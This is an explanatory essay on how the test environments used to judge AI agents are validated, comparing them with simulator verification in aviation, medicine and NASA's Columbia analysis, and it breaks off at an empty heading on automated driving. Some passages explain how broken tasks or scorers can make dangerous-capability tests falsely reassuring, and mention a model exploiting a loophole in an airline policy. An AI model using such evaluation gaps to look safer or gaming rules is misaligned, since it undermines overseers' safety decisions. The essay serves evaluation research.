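# Who validates the test environments used to certify AI systems as safe

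## What a test environment is and what it means to validate one

A test environment is everything an AI system encounters during a test, together with the scorer that judges the system and the record of what happened. Early tests of language models needed little of this, because a tester just asked a question and compared the answer with a key. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it query databases, send messages and run commands. Each step an agent takes changes what it encounters next, so testers need to build a place for it to act in. Developers, universities and government institutes build these environments from simulated offices, sandboxed computers (machines sealed off from the outside world), invented customers and automatic scorers. They use the results to judge what a system can do and how it is likely to behave after release.

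These environments are software, and they contain faults. A task may be impossible to solve, or a simulated customer may behave unlike any real one. Engineers who rely on simulators in aviation or medicine test the simulator before they trust its results, and they call this verification and validation. In AI research, the same words usually refer to testing the AI system. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating agents, four fifths of them from 2025 and 2026. In this survey, validation means checking the agent, which is a separate task from checking the environment it is tested in.

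### The parts of an environment

An airline, for example, might test an AI agent before using it to answer customers' messages. In the test, a customer has a non-refundable $420 ticket and wants the money back. The airline's rules forbid a refund but let the customer change flights for a fee. A good agent looks up the booking, refuses the refund and offers the flight change.

The task consists of the starting situation, the request and the criteria for success. It takes place in a simulated world, which contains a database of invented bookings, a document of the airline's rules and a simulated user. The simulated user is usually a second language model that plays the customer from a script the agent cannot see. The agent acts on this world through tools, which in this example look up a booking, issue a refund and change a flight. A boundary separates the test from everything else, so the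 refund tool moves no real money, and the agent can reach neither the internet nor the file with the expected answer. The harness is the software that gives the agent its instructions, passes its tool calls to the database and returns the results. When the conversation ends, the scorer, which may be a program, an AI model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. The transcript records the agent's reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results.

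Each task in *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, pairs a hidden instruction for the simulated user with a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. The instruction specifies the user's identity, intent and preferences in enough detail that the rules the agent must follow permit only one outcome. A program can then score the run from the final state of the database and the agent's messages. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the later benchmarks τ²-bench and IntellAgent keep the same structure of tools, database, policy and simulated user.

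A test's result can depend on what the scorer checks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the refund test, an agent could call the refund tool and then politely refuse the customer, and a scorer that read only the messages would pass it. A scorer that read only the database would pass an agent that did nothing, because the correct final state is the same as the starting state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

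The harness also affects the score. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and its harness together, so a poor harness can make a capable model look weak.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Simulation engineers have exact terms for checking a simulator. The US Department of Defense's instruction on modelling and simulation (2024) defines verification as determining that a simulation and its data "accurately represent the developer's conceptual description and specifications". Validation is determining the degree to which they accurately represent the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose, and a named person or organisation must make that decision. Validation and accreditation both depend on the intended use, which is the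 particular decision that the results are meant to support. The department expects a detailed statement of the intended use, covering the class of problem, how the user will apply the simulation and the kind of output.

Suppose the specification for the refund test has four requirements. The customer asks for a refund three times and then gives up. The refund tool works on any booking. The database returns to its starting state before every run. The scorer passes a run only if no refund exists at the end and the agent has offered to change the flight. The environment passes verification when an engineer reads the code, runs a known correct solution through the test and confirms that all four requirements are met.

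Now suppose the intended use is to decide whether the agent can handle the airline's refund requests without supervision. Some real customers write in half-sentences. Some say that a relative has died, and a few paste in a forged email in which a manager promises the refund. Hardly any give up after three attempts. An agent that refuses the scripted customer in 99 runs out of 100 might pay one real customer in ten, and the test would not reveal it. Every part of the simulation matches the specification, but the specification describes the wrong customers. To find that fault, the airline has to compare the simulation with something outside it, which the department calls a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the thing simulated. The airline's records of past refund conversations would do.

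The same environment could be adequate for another purpose. An engineer checking whether last night's update broke the refund tool doesn't need realistic customers. So it makes little sense to call an environment "validated" without naming a use.

A comparison with real people shows how large the gap can be. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, took retail tasks from τ-bench and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks that it had solved in all five. To measure the mismatch they took the gap between the two success rates at each level and averaged the gaps:

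mismatch = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with human customers at level i, sᵢ the rate with simulated ones, and wᵢ the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants the mismatch came to 15.1 percentage points.

The overall success rate would have hidden most of the difference between simulated and real customers. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American customers, compared with an average of 50% across the six difficulty levels in simulation. But with people it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three simulated runs out of five. The first gap is probably overstated, because an agent that really solves a task one time in five will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Some of the "unsolvable" tasks may therefore have been ones the agent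 failed by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, since the agent averaged about 68% over all 115 retail tasks and its success rate should have moved up towards that average on a repeat. However, three tasks per level is a small sample.

The mismatch also differed between groups. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A reader of the benchmark would have attributed that difference to the agent. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than people are, which can explain these results without any programming error.

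### Scoring errors and safety errors

A score can be wrong about what happened inside the test, even before anyone compares the test with the real world. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions that, if both hold, make the score track the capability the test is meant to measure. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has that capability. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports a success if and only if the agent solved the task.

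When either condition fails, one of two scoring errors follows. A false success is a run that the scorer counts as solved when it was not, as when the do-nothing agent gets credit for refusing a refund. A false failure is a run that the scorer counts as unsolved although the agent solved it or no agent could have. In the refund test, a scorer that searched for the word "non-refundable" would fail an agent that wrote "we can't give money back on this fare". Anthropic describes a similar fault that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the scorer looked in only one place.

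Whether a failure is false sometimes depends on what the test is for. In another case from the same guide, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in the airline policy and got the customer a better solution than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. That failure is false if the test is meant to measure helpfulness to customers, but an airline that wants to know whether an agent will respect the purpose of its rules might well let the score stand.

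A scoring error can make a system look safer than it is (false reassurance) or more dangerous than it is (a false alarm), depending on what the test is for. In a test for dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network, success is evidence of danger, whereas in a test for harmful behaviour, the scorer looks for the harm itself.

| Purpose of the test | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
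| Dangerous capability | A solved or unsolvable task counts as a failure | False reassurance |
| Dangerous capability | A shortcut or an empty answer counts as a solution | False alarm |
| Harmful behaviour | The scorer misses harm that occurred | False reassurance |
| Harmful behaviour | The scorer records harm that did not occur | False alarm |

Suppose the airline's security team uses the refund environment to test whether an agent could commit fraud, but a bug makes the refund tool reject every call. Every model scores zero, including one that would empty the airline's accounts in real use. A partial fault can be just as misleading when a decision depends on a threshold. If a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 12 of 20 hacking tasks, but nine of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 11 and the safeguards are never triggered.

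The corresponding fault in a test for harmful behaviour is in the scorer. If the scorer checks only for entries marked "refund", an agent that gives the forbidden $420 as a travel voucher passes the test.

Benchmark authors have mostly worried about scores that are too high. Zhu and colleagues allow for errors in both directions, but the measured examples they open with are all overestimates. This focus is natural for ordinary benchmarks, where people want high scores to advertise and so have a motive to investigate low ones. When a current model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises developers to suspect a broken task before they suspect the model. In a test for dangerous capability, everyone involved hopes for a score of zero, so the motive to look for a bug is much weaker. Deflated scores are therefore often the greater danger to a safety decision. But where a test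 awards points for good conduct, an inflated score is the one that gives false reassurance, and an agent that does nothing appears well behaved.

### What rests on the results, and whether anyone certifies a model

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, use such tests to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and cite the results in their published risk reports. Governments also test models. On May 5, 2026, a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.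 The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the centre focuses on.

All this testing is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, that section cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September,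 as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sees the order as continuing a federal approach based largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not give the institute new models to test.

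Certification has a stricter meaning than any of this. In the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, it is a kind of attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the standard's text, defines attestation as issuing a statement that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. Certification is attestation by a third party, whereas a statement from the product's own maker is a declaration. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, associates certification most often with management systems, such as a company's procedures for information security. Accreditation in the military sense used in simulation engineering applies to a simulator, but in the ISO standard, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, it is a third party's attestation that a laboratory, certifier or other body that performs such assessments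 is competent and impartial.

By the ISO definition, neither the American nor the British arrangement certifies a frontier model as safe. The government testers measure capabilities and share what they find, but they do not attest that a model has met a set of safety requirements. The label "covered frontier model" means that a model's cyber capabilities have crossed a threshold, not that the government has approved it. In practice, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, the label determines which models the government asks to see early. A certificate for a developer's information security would cover the company's procedures but not the model's behaviour. The closest thing to a certificate is the developer's own risk report, which resembles a declaration if the developer set the requirements before seeing the results. Calling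 a frontier model "certified" in 2026 therefore means only, in a loose sense, that its developer has judged it safe enough to release, sometimes with access to a government's test results.

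## How engineers check that a simulator can be trusted

Engineers who rely on a simulator first verify it and then validate it. Verification means testing whether the program solves its equations correctly, then estimating the numerical error in each calculation. Validation means comparing the results with measurements of the real system.

Most of these methods come from simulations of physical processes such as air flow, heat and mechanical stress. In the 1990s, the American engineer Patrick Roache developed a widely used way of reporting numerical error, and Oberkampf and Roy's textbook *Verification and Validation in Scientific Computing* (2010) collected the field's methods. Robert Sargent, whose definitions many simulation engineers use, adds a check before any code is written on whether the model's assumptions suit its intended use. The airline's refund test would fail that check because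 its customers are unrealistic.

The order matters because errors can cancel. If a programming mistake raises a computed pressure by 2% and a wrong assumption about friction lowers it by 2%, the result will match the experiment. Engineers may then conclude that the simulator works, even though the errors may not cancel under other conditions. If the result doesn't match, they may redesign a sound model when the fault was in the code. In its handbook on simulation, NASA (2026) calls validation before full verification "a highly risky practice" for these reasons.

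### Testing the code on problems with known answers

Code verification begins with ordinary software testing. Engineers inspect the program against its specification, test each part separately and rerun the tests after every change. But a program can pass these tests and still solve its equations slightly incorrectly, so engineers also run it on problems whose exact solution they know, such as heat spreading along a uniform bar. Few such problems exist for complicated equations, and simple problems leave much of the code unused.

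In the method of manufactured solutions, an engineer picks a solution first and then works out which problem it solves. For example, given the equation u″ = g(x) between x = 0 and x = 1, the engineer might choose u = sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives g = −π² sin(πx). The engineer then gives the program this g, sets u to zero at both ends and checks whether the program recovers the sine curve.

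A standard method for this equation divides the line into steps of length h and has an error proportional to h². With steps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, its errors at the midpoint are 0.0530, 0.0130 and 0.0032. Halving the step cuts the error by a factor of about four, as expected. If the error only halved, or stopped shrinking, the code would contain a fault, even though its curves might look plausible. The invented solution need not describe anything physical, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

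### Estimating the numerical error

In real use, nobody knows the exact solution to the equations a simulator solves, so engineers estimate the error by comparing the simulator's own results. A program that simulates air flow, for example, divides space into a grid of cells, and smaller cells reduce the error but make the computation slower. Engineers run the same problem on several grids and use how the answer changes to estimate the error that remains.

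Suppose engineers want to calculate the pressure recovery of a jet engine's air inlet, the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that remains when the air reaches the engine. They use three grids, each with cells half the size of the last, so the refinement ratio r is 2. The coarsest grid gives f₃ = 0.925, the middle one f₂ = 0.961 and the finest f₁ = 0.970.

On a fine enough grid, the error is roughly C·hᵖ, where h is the cell size, C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. The difference between the two coarser results should then be rᵖ times the difference between the two finer ones. Taking logarithms gives the observed order:

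p = ln((f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)) / ln r = ln(−0.036/−0.009) / ln 2 = 2

Richardson extrapolation uses this order to estimate the answer on an infinitely fine grid:

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 0.970 + 0.009/3 = 0.973

Roache's grid convergence index turns the same information into an error band around the finest result:

GCI = Fₛ · |(f₂ − f₁)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1) = 1.25 × 0.00928 / 3 ≈ 0.39%

Fₛ is a safety factor. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from the NPARC Alliance, which develops flow-simulation software, recommends a factor of 1.25 for three or more grids and 3 for two. With only the two finer grids and an assumed order of 2, the same calculation would give a band of 0.93%. Dividing by rᵖ − 1 also matters, because an engineer who reported only the difference between two runs could make that difference as small as desired by barely refining the grid.

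The tutorial works through a real inlet, for which successively finer grids give results of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. From these it calculates an observed order of convergence of 1.79, an extrapolated value of 0.97130 and a grid convergence index of 0.103%. The theoretical order is 2, and the tutorial attributes the shortfall to causes such as uneven cells, shock waves and turbulence modelling.

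All these formulas assume that the grids are fine enough for the error to follow C·hᵖ, a condition known as the asymptotic range. Phillips and Roy (2014) note that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only in this range. The tutorial checks for it by dividing the index for the two coarser grids by rᵖ times the index for the two finer ones, and interprets the result, 1.002, as a sign that the grids are well within the range. However, when p is calculated from the same three results, this ratio simplifies to f₁/f₂, which is close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close, even if the error does not follow C·hᵖ. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one or running a fourth grid is more informative.

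Some simulations never converge steadily as the grid is refined. *Sample records for grid convergence study*, a collection of abstracts, includes work on blood flow in five patients' brain aneurysms. Four of the models converged steadily, but with uncertainties of up to 12% to 16% on the finest grids. The fifth, which had the most complex shape, gave errors that oscillated as the grid changed. If the differences between results on successive grids have opposite signs, p cannot be calculated because its formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. Each patient's model therefore needed its own study, although the software was the same.

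Even a perfectly converged result shows only that the program has solved its equations. In the inlet example, 0.973 is an estimate of the model's exact solution, which may still differ from a real inlet's pressure recovery.

### Comparing the simulation with measurements

To find that difference, engineers compare a simulated value S with a measured value D. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), or V&V 20, sets out the usual method. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reaffirmed it in 2021, and it remains the current edition. The comparison error is simply E = S − D, but several things contribute to it. As Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, writes it:

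E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

The model error δ_model is what the engineers want to know. It comes from wrong or simplified assumptions. The other terms are errors in the values fed into the simulation, numerical errors and errors in the measurement. Nobody knows their exact size, but engineers can estimate an uncertainty for each and combine them into a validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

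The numerical part comes from the grid study. For the input part, engineers work out how much the result changes when each input changes slightly, or they run the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their likely ranges. The measurement part comes from the usual analysis of experimental error.

Suppose the finest grid gives S = 0.970 and a wind tunnel gives D = 0.940 for the same inlet under the same conditions. The comparison error is 0.030. If the uncertainties are 0.004 for the numerics, 0.010 for the inputs and 0.012 for the measurement, then the validation uncertainty u_val is √0.00026, or about 0.016. The comparison error is nearly twice that, so the model itself probably overstates the inlet's performance.

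However, the evidence falls slightly short of the usual 95% confidence standard. The validation uncertainty is one standard deviation, which engineers roughly double to get 95% confidence, assuming normally distributed errors. The model error then lies between −0.002 and 0.062, a range that just includes zero.

Measurement uncertainty accounts for more than half of u_val² and numerical uncertainty for about 6%, so a finer grid would waste computing time. A wind-tunnel test with half the uncertainty would reduce u_val to about 0.012. If the difference stayed at 0.030, the 95% range would then exclude zero.

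A comparison error smaller than u_val means only that the model error is too small to distinguish from the other errors. A poor experiment makes those other errors larger, so it can make an inaccurate simulator look accurate. With a measurement uncertainty of 0.040, the inlet simulation would appear to agree with the wind tunnel, although the model would be no better. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) explain in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure assesses the model error without regard to whether the result meets a requirement. That requirement has to come from the intended use. This model would be accurate enough for a designer who needs the pressure recovery to within 0.10, but not for one who needs it to within 0.01.

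### Comparing results that vary from run to run

Many simulators give a different result each time, and so do the systems they imitate, so comparing one simulated result with one real result is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues address this problem in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, using tests of trucks' emergency brakes in which the real control software runs in a simulated road scene. They separate validation of the test environment from validation of the braking system. They call an environment validated only after several paired runs in simulation and on a test track, and use the weaker term "plausibilization" for a single pair.

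A simulated run matches a track run only if both have the same pass or fail results and the vehicles' paths, speeds and headings stay close throughout. Without the second condition, a simulated truck that stopped because its brakes worked could match a real one that stopped for some other reason. Reisgys and colleagues base the permitted difference on how much repeated runs of the same scenario vary.

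When engineers have many runs, they can compare whole distributions with the area metric, which Oberkampf and Roy describe in their textbook. Let F_S(x) be the share of simulated runs with a result of x or less, and F_D(x) the same share for real runs. Plotted on one graph, each is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The metric is the area between them:

d = ∫ |F_S(x) − F_D(x)| dx

The answer has the same unit as the quantity itself. If both sets contain the same number of runs, engineers can calculate it by sorting each set, pairing the values in order and averaging the differences.

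Suppose a truck brakes for a stationary car, and engineers record the gap left between them. Four simulated runs leave gaps of 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.2 metres, and four runs on the track leave 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 metres. Both sets average 3.0 metres, so comparing averages shows no error. The paired differences are 1.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 metres, which average to an area metric of 0.85 metres. The simulator matches the average but understates how much real stops vary, and that variation determines whether a truck sometimes hits the car.

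The metric has weaknesses that matter for safety. It can be above zero by chance, because two small sets of runs from the same simulator would rarely match exactly. Rare failures also have little effect on it. If a simulator is right in 99 runs out of 100 but overstates the gap by 3 metres in the other, the metric rises by only 0.03 metres, even if that run ends in a crash. Engineers who care about rare accidents need to examine the extremes separately. Many also need to compare several quantities at once, and in 2024 ASME published a method for doing so, VVUQ 20.1.

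### The Crater model and the loss of Columbia

Checking a simulator against measurements supports trusting it only under conditions similar to those measured. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as the region of inputs for which a simulation's results compare favourably with the reference they are checked against. NASA's handbook recommends that validation cases include emergencies, unexpected operator actions and transitions between conditions, because the real system will almost certainly encounter some of them.

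The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen outside that domain. During the launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether it could return safely. They had no clear picture of the damage, so they turned to Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the formula as:

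p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρ_P is its density. V is the speed at which it hits the tile head-on, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The formula came from Apollo-era work on micrometeoroids, and engineers had adapted it for the shuttle by firing small pieces of foam and ice at single tiles.

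| Quantity | Range checked for Crater | Foam in the Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The board's best estimate was that the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest debris in the tests. One of the engineers' two estimates of its dimensions implied 640 times the volume. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle. But the foam's density, speed and proportions were all within the tested ranges, so an engineer who checked only those would have seen nothing wrong.

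If speed and materials stay the same, the formula's predicted depth grows with L^0.45 · d^0.55, where L is the cylinder's length and d is its diameter. The engineers had to extrapolate from a test cylinder 3 inches long and 3/8 of an inch across to one 20 inches long and 6 inches across, which multiplies the predicted depth by about eleven. An error of 0.1 in the exponent for diameter would change the prediction by about a third. Tests on single tiles also could not show how a group of tiles would respond to a large block.

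Crater predicted that the foam would have gone all the way through the tile, exposing the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small debris, so they regarded it as "conservative". They also knew that it ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Discounting the result because of that layer had some physical basis, but the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris in the tests. The board considered Crater's precision unknown outside its validated limits. The engineers therefore had no measurements to show whether it would overestimate or underestimate the damage from a piece that large.

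The fatal damage occurred on the leading edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard material that Crater did not cover. The team instead used a similar formula, which engineers had checked in 1984 against cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. Of 15 possible impacts that the team considered, one hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees. The team judged that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but they did no further analysis of the leading edge.

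Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on February 1, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board. That July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a leading-edge panel, and it punched a hole 400 mm square, Warwick reported. According to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board later concluded that foam had critically damaged the shuttle's leading edge and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing debris damage.

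Crater's warning concerned the tiles, but the decisive damage was elsewhere, so the failure was not simply that people ignored a correct warning. It also had causes outside the formulas. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and did not consult the more experienced team that had done this work previously. Nobody fully explained the assumptions and uncertainty to the managers, who never obtained images of the wing in orbit.

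### How much checking a decision needs

NASA wrote its simulation standard partly in response to the Columbia investigation. The current edition has 43 requirements, but a project must follow them only if a NASA directive requires it. To decide how strictly to apply them, a project rates how much the simulation influences a decision and how serious the consequences would be if that decision went wrong. Influence ranges from "negligible", when there is ample evidence from the real system in its real environment, to "controlling", when the simulation is the only evidence, with no data from the real system, a similar system or another model.

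| Influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Low | Managers decide | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Low | Managers decide | Managers decide | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Low | Managers decide | Managers decide | Managers decide | Full |
| Minor | Low | Low | Low | Managers decide | Managers decide |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Managers decide |

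"Full" means the simulation is a clear candidate for every requirement, and "low" means there is no pressing reason to apply the standard. For the middle cells, the project's managers and a NASA technical authority decide together.

NASA then has engineers grade the evidence on separate factors, usually from 0 for insufficient evidence to 4 for the strongest. Five factors cover the simulator's development: the source and quality of its data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the work. Six more cover a particular use of the simulator: whether the simulator suits that use, the quality of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, how sensitive the results are to small changes, and, as with development, technical review and management. Earlier editions assessed development and use together, but the 2024 edition assesses them separately, so high grades for a simulator's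 development no longer count toward the assessment of how it is used.

For validation, a simulator with sound assumptions but no comparison with data gets a 1. It gets a 2 if its results agree with measurements from a representative system, and a 3 if they agree with the real system in a representative environment. For a 4, every output must match the real system in its actual operating environment, across the whole range of operation. On the factor for suitability of use, a simulator gets a 4 only if the new use is nearly identical to earlier ones and lies within the domain of validation. Crater's use for Columbia would have earned at most a 1 on this factor, because it departed so far from earlier uses.

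NASA advises against combining the grades into one score, because excellent code verification cannot make up for a missing comparison with reality. In a presentation on the original version of the standard, NASA (2010) quoted its warning that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale measures how rigorously people did the work, on the premise that rigorous work generally deserves more trust. That premise is reasonable, but a carefully documented simulator can still be wrong. In 2008, five of NASA's ten centres did not agree to adopt the standard.

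ASME's standard for medical devices, V&V 40 (2018), adapts several of NASA's ideas. Under the standard, the credibility a model needs depends on how much a decision relies on it and on the consequences of a wrong decision (ASME, 2026). VVUQ 40.1, a worked example that ASME published this year, concerns the tibial tray, a metal part of an artificial knee. A manufacturer makes the tray in several sizes, uses a simulation to find the size most likely to crack, and then tests that size physically. If the simulation picks the wrong size, that size may pass the physical test while a weaker one reaches patients. The manufacturer therefore needs good evidence for the model, but less than if the simulation replaced the physical test.

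Both standards depend on people judging influence and consequence honestly, and a team under pressure can get the answer it wants by rating the consequence low. In the Columbia case, the shuttle's managers officially said they believed the foam posed no safety issue before any analysis had begun. If they had applied NASA's present table on that assumption, they would have put the debris analysis in the "low" column, even though the true consequence was catastrophic and the simulation was almost the only evidence they had.

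## Who approves a simulator when its results count toward certification

During the Columbia mission, the people who needed an answer also decided how far to trust the formula that produced it. When a simulator's results count toward certifying a pilot, a medical device or a vehicle, a regulator usually decides how far to trust the simulator, or can overrule whoever does. In US military programmes, the organisation that will rely on the results decides. These arrangements differ mainly in where the real-world data come from and whether approval expires.

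| Field | Builder | Source of real-world data | Approver | Approved use | When approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight training (US) | A simulator maker, for an airline or training centre | Mainly the aircraft's manufacturer | Federal Aviation Administration | Listed tasks on one aircraft model | After a missed inspection or evaluation, or a move to another site |
| Medical devices (US) | The device's maker or a university | The developer's own studies | Food and Drug Administration | A stated question in an application | No fixed date, but a new use needs new evidence |
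| Automated driving (EU) | The vehicle's manufacturer and its suppliers | The manufacturer | A national approval authority | Tests within stated driving conditions | No fixed date, but each release needs its own documents |
| Weapons (US) | A contractor or military laboratory | Live tests and intelligence | The organisation relying on the results | One stated purpose | When the purpose or the model changes |

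### Flight simulators

Pilots do much of their training and testing in simulators, so they can learn bad habits from a simulator's errors. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must qualify each device before it is used for this, under the rules in its *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), usually called Part 60. An airline or training centre, known as the sponsor, remains responsible for the device even if another company maintains it.

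The sponsor compiles a test guide that compares the simulator's results with data from the real aircraft. Each test has its own starting conditions and tolerances. The data must include the manufacturer's flight tests, with records of the pilot's control inputs, the weather and the aircraft's weight and balance, so that the simulator can repeat each flight. Nobody may adjust the data except to correct a known calibration error, and any correction must be explained. If the evidence is insufficient, the FAA can demand more, including new flights.

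A pilot qualified on the aircraft also flies every task the simulator will be used for. A named manager at the sponsor then signs a statement that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope". FAA staff, including an agency pilot, run tests and fly the simulator.

If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a statement that identifies the aircraft's make, model and configuration and lists the approved tasks. Untested tasks, which might include flying through windshear, are left off the list. A simulator that fails the sound tests for the highest level, D, may still qualify at level C. Once a simulator qualifies, the sponsor needs separate FAA approval to use it in a particular training programme.

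A simulator stays qualified only while the checks continue. The sponsor inspects it at least four times a year and must complete a short check within the 24 hours before any use. The FAA normally inspects it every 12 months, but can extend the interval to as long as 36 months if the sponsor's quality system justifies it. A visit takes about four hours, with a third of the time spent on 8 to 15 tests from the test guide and the rest on flying the simulator. Inspectors can also arrive unannounced and watch a training session. Qualification ends automatically if the sponsor misses the required inspections, loses the test guide and does not replace it within 30 days, or moves the simulator to another location, "regardless of distance".

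A sponsor that learns of relevant new data about the aircraft has 10 days to tell the FAA and 45 days to say when it will update the simulator, or why it won't.

The rules are more lenient for new aircraft and old simulators. For a new aircraft, the FAA can grant a simulator interim qualification based on predicted data that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of flights. The interim qualification normally expires after two years. Simulators that qualified before May 31, 2016 can keep to the standards they originally met, unless the FAA orders a change for safety reasons.

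### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a simulation as part of the application it supports. Its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), recommends matching the evidence to the risk and, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, advises manufacturers on using ASME's V&V 40 standard to do so. The guidance covers models built from physics or known biological mechanisms. It does not cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, so it presumably excludes a language model playing a patient.

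The best-known case, a simulator for testing artificial pancreases, is older than the guidance. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. An overdose of insulin can kill, so developers used to test these algorithms on animals before trying them on people. The universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator to replace the animal tests, with 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Visentin explains in a doctoral thesis that the underlying model came from measurements of 204 healthy people. Healthy people make their own insulin, so the developers had to adapt the model to patients who don't. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) describes how the simulator also imitates the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the delivery of insulin by two pumps.

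The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials on January 18, 2008, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of its developers. Three months later, the agency approved a human trial on the basis of simulated tests alone. The University of Virginia reported that this cut development time from several years to six months. In the procedure Cobelli outlines, the Jaeb Center, a research organisation that coordinates clinical trials, holds a full copy of the simulator. An investigator's algorithm can therefore be tested on a copy the investigator does not control.

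The FDA accepted the simulator for a narrow purpose. Kovatchev reports that it reproduced the glucose swings of real patients after meals, which is little evidence of its accuracy during exercise or illness. But the next step was a supervised trial in people, where doctors could intervene if the algorithm made a mistake. The approval had no equivalent of the FAA's annual visit. The developers themselves updated the simulator in 2013 to better match real patients' glucose levels.

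### Automated driving

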